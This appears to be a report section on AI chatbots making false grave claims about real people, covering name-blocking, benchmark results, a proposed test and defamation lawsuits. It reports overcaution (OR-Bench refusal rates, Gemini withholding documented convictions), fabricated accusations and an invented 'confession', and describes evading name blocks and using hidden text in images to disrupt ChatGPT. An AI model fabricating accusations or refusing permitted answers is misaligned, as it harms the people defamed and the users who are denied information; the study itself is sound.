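| OpenAI | Take extra care over accuracy where an error could do real harm | A higher bar, without categories or numbers |
| Anthropic | Be calibrated, and weigh the likelihood and severity of harm | A general duty |
| Google | Avoid errors that could seriously harm health, safety or finances | A higher bar for some harms |
| xAI (2025) | Substantiate politically incorrect claims | A higher bar for a different category |
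| Meta | Users may not create defamatory content | A ban on certain requests |

None of these rules is nearly as detailed as Wikipedia's policy on living people, which specifies what kind of source an allegation needs and what to do if there isn't one.

### Blocking names

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". It did the same with a few other names, including those of people who had complained about false claims. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and ChatGPT could soon write it again.

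A block like this stops every false accusation that uses the name, but it also stops every other answer that uses it. This affects other people with the same name, none of whom had asked for the block. A teacher with a pupil called David Mayer couldn't get ChatGPT to sort the class list. ChatGPT also couldn't summarise a namesake's article, or explain that an accusation against the person who had complained was false.

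Blocking is also easy to abuse and to evade. The prompt engineer Riley Goodside showed that a blocked name in barely visible type inside an image could interrupt a conversation, and a website could use the same trick to keep ChatGPT from reading its pages. Users can evade a block by describing a person without naming them, as in "the piano tuner in that village." Developers block names one at a time, mostly after complaints, so blocking doesn't help people who never learn what landlords read about them in the model's output.

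### What the Apertus team tested

*Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes manual checks that tested directly for false accusations and could block the models' release. Testers used a two-stage prompt to try to get the models to accept a lawsuit that had never happened. They also looked for biographies accurate enough to identify a private person but wrong about that person's life. They tested in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian, choosing Serbian because it has less training text and a different alphabet.

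The models reliably rejected the invented lawsuit in every language except Serbian. They also did worst in Serbian when the testers asked questions that assumed harmful health advice was correct, so the problem probably isn't specific to lawsuits. The models refused the vast majority of requests about private people, and otherwise added disclaimers or kept the text too vague to link to a real person.

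Xu and colleagues report that results varied a good deal between languages and names, but they give no counts. "The vast majority" could mean 80% or 99%, so for the tuner the exceptions could be one landlord in five or one in a hundred.

The refusals may also have little to do with accusations. OR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. On its hardest questions, the smaller Apertus model refused 3.6% of the time after the first stage of later training and 81.5% by the end. The larger model's refusal rate rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. Some of those questions deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues trust the trend more than the exact figures. A model this cautious may refuse to discuss the tuner simply because questions about private people look risky.

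Other results suggest that the caution doesn't come from knowing what the models don't know:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to describe things that don't exist | 87% | 88% |
| Short questions about real subjects: right | 15% | 23% |
| Short questions about real subjects: wrong | 72% | 60% |
| Short questions about real subjects: declined | 13% | 17% |

These models are good at noticing that something is made up, which would help with an invented lawsuit. On real subjects, they answered more than eight questions in ten and got most of those answers wrong. If they treated private people the same way, they would have produced many false biographies, so they must be reacting to the type of request. The test doesn't show whether that type is accusations, requests about private people, or anything that looks risky.

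Anyone can also train the refusals out of Apertus because it is an open model. Xu and colleagues make this point about open models in general. They tested versions without refusals for dangers such as weapons, but don't report testing them for defamation.

### Biographies checked by their subject

Martin Monperrus, who works at KTH, a university in Stockholm, tested how accurately language models describe his own life. For *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026), he sent each model the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and marked the errors himself. The abstract mentions 29 models, but the results cover 33. Thirteen of these made no errors, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4 made nine errors, and the open model gpt-oss-20b made at least ten.

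The models gave him the wrong birth year, the wrong doctoral supervisor, awards he never won and an interest in photography. None of the errors he lists is grave, which is mildly reassuring, but 33 replies is a very small sample. Even if they all came from one model, its rate of false grave claims could still be almost 9%.

The ranking is also shaky because each model wrote only one biography. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 made no errors and GPT-5.1 made two, a difference that could easily be luck. The model with the most errors also wrote the longest reply, eight times as long as the shortest, which came from a model with no errors. Counting errors favors models that write less, whether or not they leave out the right things.

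Monperrus considers himself representative of people who aren't celebrities, but a professor with many publications has left behind far more text than a piano tuner. He also knows of nobody who shares his name. This makes the answers easier to mark, but it means the test can't catch confusion with a real criminal of the same name, one of the most likely sources of a false claim that someone was convicted.

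Monperrus's most useful result for grave claims may be a side experiment in which he gave other models a list of known errors and asked them to find any that appeared in a biography. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, found 87.5% of them, and almost everything it flagged was a real match. A developer could use the same method as a gentler alternative to blocking names. After a complaint, the developer would record the false claim, check replies about that person against it, and remove only that claim. One repetition in eight might still get through, and the check wouldn't catch a new accusation, but people who share the name could use ChatGPT normally.

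OpenAI's PersonQA covers more people. It consists of questions about publicly available facts, such as a developer might use to check how well a model knows people's lives. In April 2025, OpenAI reported these scores:

| | Right | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% |

OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more correct and more incorrect ones. In August 2025 it reported hallucination rates of 49% and 53% for its two gpt-oss models. All of these models are old now, and OpenAI scheduled o3's removal from ChatGPT for August 2026. The scores also don't distinguish an error about someone's university from an error about a criminal conviction, so they can't show whether o3's additional errors were harmless.

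### Why these tests can't isolate gravity

Suppose three models receive documents about invented people. The figures below are made up, and show how often each model repeats a claim.

| | Chess title, weak evidence | Chess title, strong evidence | Fraud conviction, weak evidence | Fraud conviction, strong evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same bar for everything | 50% | 95% | 50% | 95% |
| Never mentions crime | 50% | 95% | 2% | 2% |
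| Higher bar for grave claims | 50% | 95% | 2% | 90% |

The Apertus testers tried accusations with no evidence behind them, an extreme form of the third column. On that test, a model that never mentions crime looks as good as one with a higher bar, although only the second would tell the parent about the coach. MonperrusBench found errors only in ordinary claims, where all three models behave alike. PersonQA combines everything into two totals, but a test needs all four columns to tell the three models apart.

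### A test that would

Researchers could extend the chess-and-fraud experiment proposed earlier to a whole invented town. A program would randomly assign a chess title to one resident in 20 and a fraud conviction to one in 20, then generate forum posts and newspaper reports about the residents with known error rates. The researchers could then calculate how likely each claim is, given the documents. With the bar set at 50% for chess and 99% for fraud, they could also work out what a model should do with each claim.

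| Evidence | Strength | Chance the claim is true | Chess title | Fraud conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forum post | 10 | 34% | Leave out | Leave out |
| One newspaper report | 100 | 84% | Include | Leave out |
| Two independent reports | 10,000 | 99.8% | Include | Include |

The middle row shows how a higher bar for grave claims differs from a single bar for all claims, and the bottom row shows how it differs from saying nothing about crime.

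The researchers should state in the prompt how reliable the sources are and how common convictions are in the town. They should also ask the model, in a separate chat, to estimate the probability of each claim, then compare claims about chess titles and convictions that it rated equally likely. Otherwise, a model that merely rates convictions as rarer than chess titles would seem to be taking harm into account.

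The program can vary residents' fame by including 2, 20 or 200 other documents about each one on unrelated subjects, such as parking policy. This shows whether a model is more likely to repeat an accusation just because it has read a lot about the person. It is only a rough substitute for real fame, which a model learns about in training. The researchers could instead add the documents to an open model's training text.

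Two kinds of claim, three levels of evidence and three levels of fame make 18 combinations. With 170 residents in each, or 3,060 in all, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% to 45% between two combinations. About 415 of the weakly supported convictions would be false. If a model repeated none of them, the researchers could be 95% confident that it repeats less than about 0.7% of such accusations.

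Once this works for fraud, the researchers can repeat it for death, illness and suicide, and in other languages. They should also count insinuations as accusations and vary the question, from "Who is he?" to "Does he have a criminal record?" and "Why did he go to prison?"

The results should report separately how many false claims of a conviction the model repeated and how many well-supported true ones it withheld, because a single score can hide a value judgment about how much each error matters. Suppose a test contains 500 true, well-supported claims and 500 false, weakly supported ones. Model A reports 450 of the true claims and 5 of the false ones, while model B reports nothing. If each true claim reported earns 1 point and each false one loses 99, model A scores −45 and model B scores 0.

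| Points lost for withholding a true conviction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −45 | 0 |
| 5 | −295 | −2,500 |

The silent model scores higher if there is no penalty for withholding, but much lower if each instance loses 5 points. A reader who sees both counts can decide which model is better for landlords and which is better for parents.

Invented people can't show what a model has already learned about real ones, so the test also needs real names. To test true grave claims, researchers could compare public figures with thoroughly documented convictions to equally famous people who have none. To test false ones, they could recruit several hundred volunteers to check their own biographies, as Monperrus did. People with convictions might not want to take part, and nobody can check a report of their own suicide, so the volunteers would mainly reveal invented crimes and illnesses.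 The researchers should show each reply only to the volunteer it describes, because publishing a false accusation would cause the harm they are trying to measure.

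## False claims by deployed systems and how courts have judged them

Chatbots and AI search summaries have made grave false claims about real people, some of whom have sued or complained to a regulator. In most of these cases we can work out roughly what evidence the system had, which matters because a check that catches one kind of mistake often misses another.

### Accusations made from nothing

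In May 2023 a journalist who edits a gun-rights website used ChatGPT to summarise a new lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against the attorney general of Washington state. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes the chat logs. The journalist first pasted in parts of the lawsuit, which ChatGPT summarised accurately. He then started a new chat and gave it only a link. The model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had no internet access and replied that it couldn't read documents.

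The journalist entered the link again, and ChatGPT produced a summary of a different lawsuit, about a treasurer accused of embezzlement. On the next attempt, it identified the treasurer as Mark Walters, a radio host. Walters had never been the foundation's treasurer, and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. When the journalist asked for the paragraph about Walters, ChatGPT made one up. The case number it gave belonged to an unrelated case.

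On the same day, ChatGPT summarised a lawsuit correctly when it had the text and invented an accusation when it didn't. A program that allowed claims about a lawsuit only when the model had the text would have stopped the accusation, whatever probability the model gave it. Ordinary testing might well have missed the problem, since Walters and the journalist both entered the same prompts the next day and neither got the accusation again.

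When a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely said he had been sentenced to 21 years in prison for murdering two of his sons, as BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* reports. He was not a public figure, so the model probably had very little text about him. But the story gave the correct number and sex of his children and the right home town, according to Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025). Those details may have come from training text or been correct by chance. Either way, they would persuade a neighbour that the story was about him.

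ChatGPT had falsely called a man a murderer, but it stopped after it began searching the web when people asked about a person. *AI hallucinations*, by noyb, the Austrian privacy group that filed a complaint for him, points out that the false information may still be in the model. He can't be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model.

In *Complaint*, Starbuck (2025), an American activist, accuses Google of giving users a false biography of him for nearly two years. He is suing over 22 statements from August to October 2025, including claims of criminal convictions and accusations of sexual assault, and says Google's models also made up sources for their claims. Google does not claim that any of the 22 statements is true. Its spokesperson, quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, said that most of the allegations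 concern Bard, an older chatbot whose errors Google dealt with in 2023, and that a creative user can get any chatbot to produce something misleading.

The dates don't fit the first half of that answer very well. The second half could be right, since no court has yet examined the prompts. If Starbuck is right that the sources were invented, requiring a model to cite a source for each accusation would not have helped him unless a person or program also opened each citation and read it.

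### The whistleblower described as a convict

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, once worked for a banknote-printing company owned by Australia's central bank, and told the authorities that people there were bribing foreign officials. ChatGPT falsely stated that he was one of the guilty and had been sentenced to prison. In March 2023 his lawyers threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation, but he dropped the plan the next year, after a newer version had stopped making the claim. His name was later among those that caused ChatGPT to stop responding and show an error message.

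In 2024, Microsoft's Copilot made false claims about a German journalist who had spent years reporting on trials. It falsely described him as the perpetrator of crimes he had covered, including child abuse, and as an escaped psychiatric patient. Microsoft removed the claims after he complained, but they reappeared within days.

There was plenty of text naming each man. Hood's name appeared near the word "bribery" because he had reported the bribes. A whistleblower's name turns up in such articles about as often as a culprit's, so the pairing has a likelihood ratio of roughly 1 as evidence of guilt and shouldn't change the probability. A model that treats the pairing as strong evidence will become more confident of guilt with every article that contains it. The research on questions about scientists suggested that witnesses and court reporters would be at risk of this error, and these two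 cases are examples.

### The wrong man

In December 2025 a First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. Organisers had read an AI Overview, the summary Google puts above its search results, which falsely described him as a sex offender. Google's system had apparently confused him with another man with the same surname. The summary later changed, and the First Nation apologised.

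A mistake like this can happen even when the source documents are reliable. Suppose a court report makes it 99.9% certain that a man of that name has a conviction, and there is a 60% chance that he is the man the user asked about. The claim about the man the user asked about is then only about 60% likely to be true. A model that checks the quality of the report but not whether it is about the right man will wrongly treat the claim as meeting a 99% bar.

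### Sources that don't support the claim

James Keene's life became the television series *Black Bird*. He went to prison on a drug charge, and the FBI got him to befriend another prisoner, a suspected serial killer. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his unproven allegations. Keene says that in May 2025 an AI Overview falsely stated that he was serving life without parole, "according to Wikipedia", and later that the sentence was for murdering three women. He says the Wikipedia article made no such claims. The other prisoner is serving life without parole, so Google's system probably attributed that man's sentence to Keene.

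Keene complained several times that May and June. By his account, Google apologised privately and blamed an unknown error in its AI. He alleges that in June 2026 an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. Others that summer and autumn called him a drug and gun dealer and a "kingpin". He disputes both descriptions and says he has never faced a weapons charge. These later statements are harder for Google to catch than the life-sentence claim because they exaggerate something real.

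An AI Overview similarly linked two Munich publishing companies to scams by wrongly applying a warning about a different company to them. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026), the summary appeared when a user accepted Google's suggestion to add the word "scam" to the search. The added word made the search a leading question. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing over an Overview that, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued the company.

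These errors ought to be the easiest to prevent, because the system has the page and a second program can check whether it makes that claim about that person. The same check would not have helped MacIsaac if the page didn't make clear which man it was about. It would not have helped Hood either, because the ChatGPT of early 2023 relied on its training and had no articles open to check against.

### Death, suicide and illness

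In December 2024, an iPhone feature that condenses notifications combined three BBC news alerts into one. Two parts of the summary were accurate, but the third was a false claim that the man charged with killing an American insurance executive had shot himself. Apple's system introduced the error while shortening a correct BBC alert. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, which gave readers reason to trust it. The BBC complained, and in January 2025 Apple switched off the summaries for all news apps.

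Apple's fix was blunt because it also removed every accurate summary. But a phone alert has no room for evidence or context, and the user can read the original headline with one tap. Because so little is lost by omitting the summary, the formula sets a very high bar for reporting a suicide in a phone alert.

Mistaken identity also causes false reports of death. In 2025 the humorist Dave Barry found that Google's AI Overview described him as dead, apparently because a man of the same name had died in Boston. Barry reported the error. By his account, the summary then changed to describe him as alive, then as dead again, and finally as alive.

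Audits of news answers have mostly found the opposite mistake, in which a chatbot treats a dead person as living. For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), BBC journalists rated four chatbots' 362 answers to news questions and found significant problems in 51%. In December 2024, ChatGPT described a Hamas leader as still in his post, although he had been killed that July. Perplexity gave the wrong date for a television presenter's death. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, then ran a larger audit with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 2,700 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45%, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%. Several weeks after Pope Francis died, some chatbots still named him as the current pope.

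The models in both audits are old now, but their errors show a danger in setting a high bar for claims of death. If a model must be 99% confident before it reports that somebody has died, and otherwise describes him as alive, it will keep naming dead popes as the current pope. "He is alive" is also a claim, though a much less harmful one when wrong. When a model has only one unconfirmed report of a death, it should avoid both claims, for instance by giving the date of its latest reliable information.

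The BBC's audit also found that the chatbot Gemini left out well-documented convictions when asked about a nurse whom juries had found guilty of murdering babies. It answered that people must decide for themselves whether she was innocent or guilty, which a reader might mistake for caution.

None of the lawsuits described here is about a false claim of illness, perhaps because the plaintiff would have to discuss their health in public.

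### What the courts decided

| Case | Date | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters v. OpenAI (Georgia) | May 2025 | After both sides gathered evidence | OpenAI won |
| Two publishers v. Google (Munich) | 2026 | Temporary injunction | Publishers won, Google plans to appeal |
| Starbuck v. Google (Delaware) | July 2026 | Before evidence-gathering | Case goes ahead |
| Keene v. Google (federal court, Illinois) | September 2026 | Before evidence-gathering | Part of the case goes ahead |

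Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) sets out three grounds for the Georgia ruling. First, a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken ChatGPT's summary as fact. The journalist had seen OpenAI's general warnings and ChatGPT's message that it couldn't open the link, and he soon knew the story was false. Second, Walters couldn't show even negligence, let alone the actual malice a public figure must prove, because he offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. Third, Walters admitted he had suffered no harm, and he had told friends how much publicity the case was bringing him.

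Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a product that it knew would make things up. The judge answered that this reasoning would make a developer liable for every error, however careful it had been. That seems right, but a plaintiff might still show negligence by naming a particular precaution, such as blocking claims about a lawsuit whose text the model hasn't seen, and showing that it was inexpensive and effective. Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that if courts judge care by the industry's usual practice, a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the standard it has to meet.

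The Delaware ruling is much less of a victory for Starbuck than it may sound. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Adams (2026) had to accept his factual allegations for the moment and ask only whether he could possibly win. Even weak evidence counted under that standard. Starbuck says Google's AI told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had engineered it to damage people like him. Google objected that Starbuck was relying on the confession of a system he called a habitual fabricator. Judge Adams replied that the confession might be true, which was enough at this stage. It probably isn't true, because nothing suggests that the chatbot could look up what it had told other users, and a chatbot can easily invent a number that specific.

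Surviving a motion to dismiss also doesn't predict who will win. In January 2024, the Gwinnett County Superior Court in Georgia refused to dismiss Walters's case with a one-page *Order Denying Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss Plaintiff’s Amended Complaint*. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* observes that the order gave no explanation. Walters lost on every ground sixteen months later.

Keene's case is at about the same stage as Starbuck's. Judge Thomas Durkin treated Keene as a limited public figure, so he too must prove actual malice. On 14 October 2026, Keene filed an amended complaint that includes the newer statements.

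The Munich court went furthest, treating the AI Overview as Google's own statement because the summary combined and rewrote other people's text into something new. PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that none of the cited pages made the connections in the summary, and that the court held Google responsible because only Google can influence the algorithms. The court rejected Google's request for the reduced liability that search engines in Germany have long had for the pages they list. Google faces fines of up to $285,000 if it repeats the claims, according to *Google found responsible for AI-generated search results*.

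The plaintiffs were companies and the order is temporary, so it supports only limited conclusions, though its reasoning seems to apply equally to a person. American law has a comparable distinction. Section 230, a federal statute, protects websites from liability for what other people post, and *Large Libel Models* argues that it would probably protect ordinary search results but not text that Google's AI has helped to create.

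### Do warnings suffice?

Google and OpenAI both argue that their warnings stop reasonable people from taking a chatbot's output as fact. Law360's *Google* (2026) reports that Google made this argument about AI Overviews in January 2026. The argument has some merit. Warnings are honest, and AEI, an American think tank, argues that the Walters ruling encourages companies to be open about their products' faults. If warnings brought no legal benefit, companies might disclose less about those faults.

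But the Walters ruling rested on much more than a general warning. The journalist had the real lawsuit, sat on the board of the foundation that had filed it, and had known Walters for years. Even so, OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its brief that he suspected for a while that ChatGPT had found another lawsuit against Walters in files the public couldn't see. He searched the web for the accusation and telephoned the head of the foundation, which is more checking than a landlord choosing between two applicants for a flat will do.

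A general warning also applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't help the landlord decide which claim to doubt. If he doubted every claim, he would have no reason to use the product. Google normally puts a notice on AI Overviews that AI can make mistakes, but the organisers of MacIsaac's concert still cancelled it.

And the warning goes to the landlord, although the tuner bears most of the risk. The Munich court rejected the idea that a reader's ability to check a claim generally excuses the company that made it. The question is still open in the American cases. Judge Adams declined to consider Google's warnings because nothing before the court showed what they contained or who had seen them. Judge Durkin found a factual dispute over whether Keene's readers saw a warning at all. Delaware law also doesn't require that anyone believed the statement, so one of the arguments that defeated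 Walters is unavailable there.

A specific warning can be more useful than a general one. When ChatGPT wrote "I can't open this link", it accurately told the journalist what was wrong. Its mistake was to produce a summary anyway one message later.

### Does a complaint create a duty to correct?

Starbuck and Keene rely on notice, arguing that once a person has told a company that its system is making a false accusation, the company can no longer plead ignorance when the accusation appears again. Starbuck first complained publicly in December 2023 and exchanged emails with a Google employee, who wrote two months later that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. His letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department. The first of the 22 statements dates from 14 August.

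Twenty months, unlike two days, is not a short time to correct a language model, but the early complaints concerned different statements by an older chatbot, and the court hasn't seen the letters. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that the people responsible for the output knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. His case on this point looks strong if the letters listed these same accusations, but if they complained only in general terms, Google can say it didn't know what to fix.

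Whatever the law requires, a model's developer should treat a complaint as evidence that a claim may be false. Suppose people whom a chatbot accuses falsely are 20 times as likely to complain as people it accuses correctly. A claim that just meets a 99.5% bar has odds of 199 to 1 of being true. A complaint lowers those odds to about 10 to 1, or 91%, so the model should stop making the claim. If the developer has a court judgment that makes a conviction 99.99% certain, the same complaint lowers the probability only to 99.8%, which is still above the bar, so a complaint alone wouldn't stop the model from reporting the conviction.

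The factor of 20 is invented, and it would shrink once guilty people learned that complaining gets claims removed. If they complained half as often as the innocent, the probability of the claim at 99.5% would drop only to 99%, right at the bar. So a company that receives a complaint needs to check the evidence instead of deleting whatever anyone objects to.

Blocking one sentence would have helped Starbuck very little, since the 22 statements allege many different things. When someone has a credible complaint, it would be better to require that the model make no crime-related claim about that person unless a checked source supports it. The company would then repeat the original questions after every update, because the accusations against the German reporter returned within days and Keene alleges that the life sentence attributed to him reappeared after a year.

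European data-protection law comes closest to an explicit duty of this kind. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), organisations must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase errors. noyb argues that OpenAI breaks this rule by knowingly letting ChatGPT produce defamatory statements. The duty also applies to small errors. IAPP's *Alleged AI chatbot hallucination becomes basis of GDPR complaint* (2024) notes that noyb had earlier complained that ChatGPT gave the wrong birthday for noyb's founder.

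Other parts of the GDPR do set tighter limits on the use of data about some grave subjects, including health and criminal convictions. But the regulation covers only living people, so it does little for parents who read a false account of their son's suicide. It is also unclear whether the Norwegian regulator has decided the father's complaint, and so whether "every reasonable step" could mean retraining a model.

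Notice helps only people who find out about the false claim. The Norwegian father found out when he happened to ask ChatGPT about himself, but the tuner knows only that he keeps losing flats.

### Why incident lists can't give error rates

Several organisations collect cases like these, but the number of cases recorded for a chatbot does not show how often it makes false accusations. Suppose one chatbot answers 100 million questions about people in a month and makes a false accusation in one of every 100,000 answers, while another answers a million and makes one in every 1,000. Each produces 1,000 false accusations. If one in 500 reaches the press and is recorded, each chatbot has two entries, although any given answer from the second is a hundred times as likely to contain a false accusation.

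The list can't show the difference because nobody has counted the questions. It also omits most false accusations, and those it includes are unusual. Walters, Starbuck, Keene and MacIsaac all have an audience, so they are more likely than a private person to hear about a false claim, and newspapers are more likely to report it. A list of such people could suggest that fame increases the risk, but research on obscure subjects mostly suggests the opposite.

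It isn't clear what to count as an incident. Starbuck's suit could be one incident, or 22, or one for every user who read a false statement. Walters's case has an entry, although only one man saw the claim and it harmed nobody.

Some entries aren't reliable either. *Google Faces Defamation Lawsuit Over AI-Generated Falsehoods* (2026), from the OECD's monitor, has an AI-written summary that presents Bard's false statements about Starbuck as established fact, though the entry's longer explanation does include the word "allegedly". Judge Adams had expressly declined to endorse the allegations, and Starbuck isn't suing over the statements Bard made in 2023. The summary, in a list of AI errors about people, thus presents an allegation as proven, which is the same kind of mistake as reporting a charge as a conviction.

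Incidents are still useful for finding out how systems fail, and each of the mechanisms above suggests a test. Measuring how often they fail requires choosing the questions first and then checking all the answers, as the BBC and the EBU did. They found major inaccuracies in 20% of the answers, but that figure covers news questions in general and counts wrong dates together with other inaccuracies. No comparable audit has measured how often a chatbot falsely tells a landlord that an applicant has been to prison.
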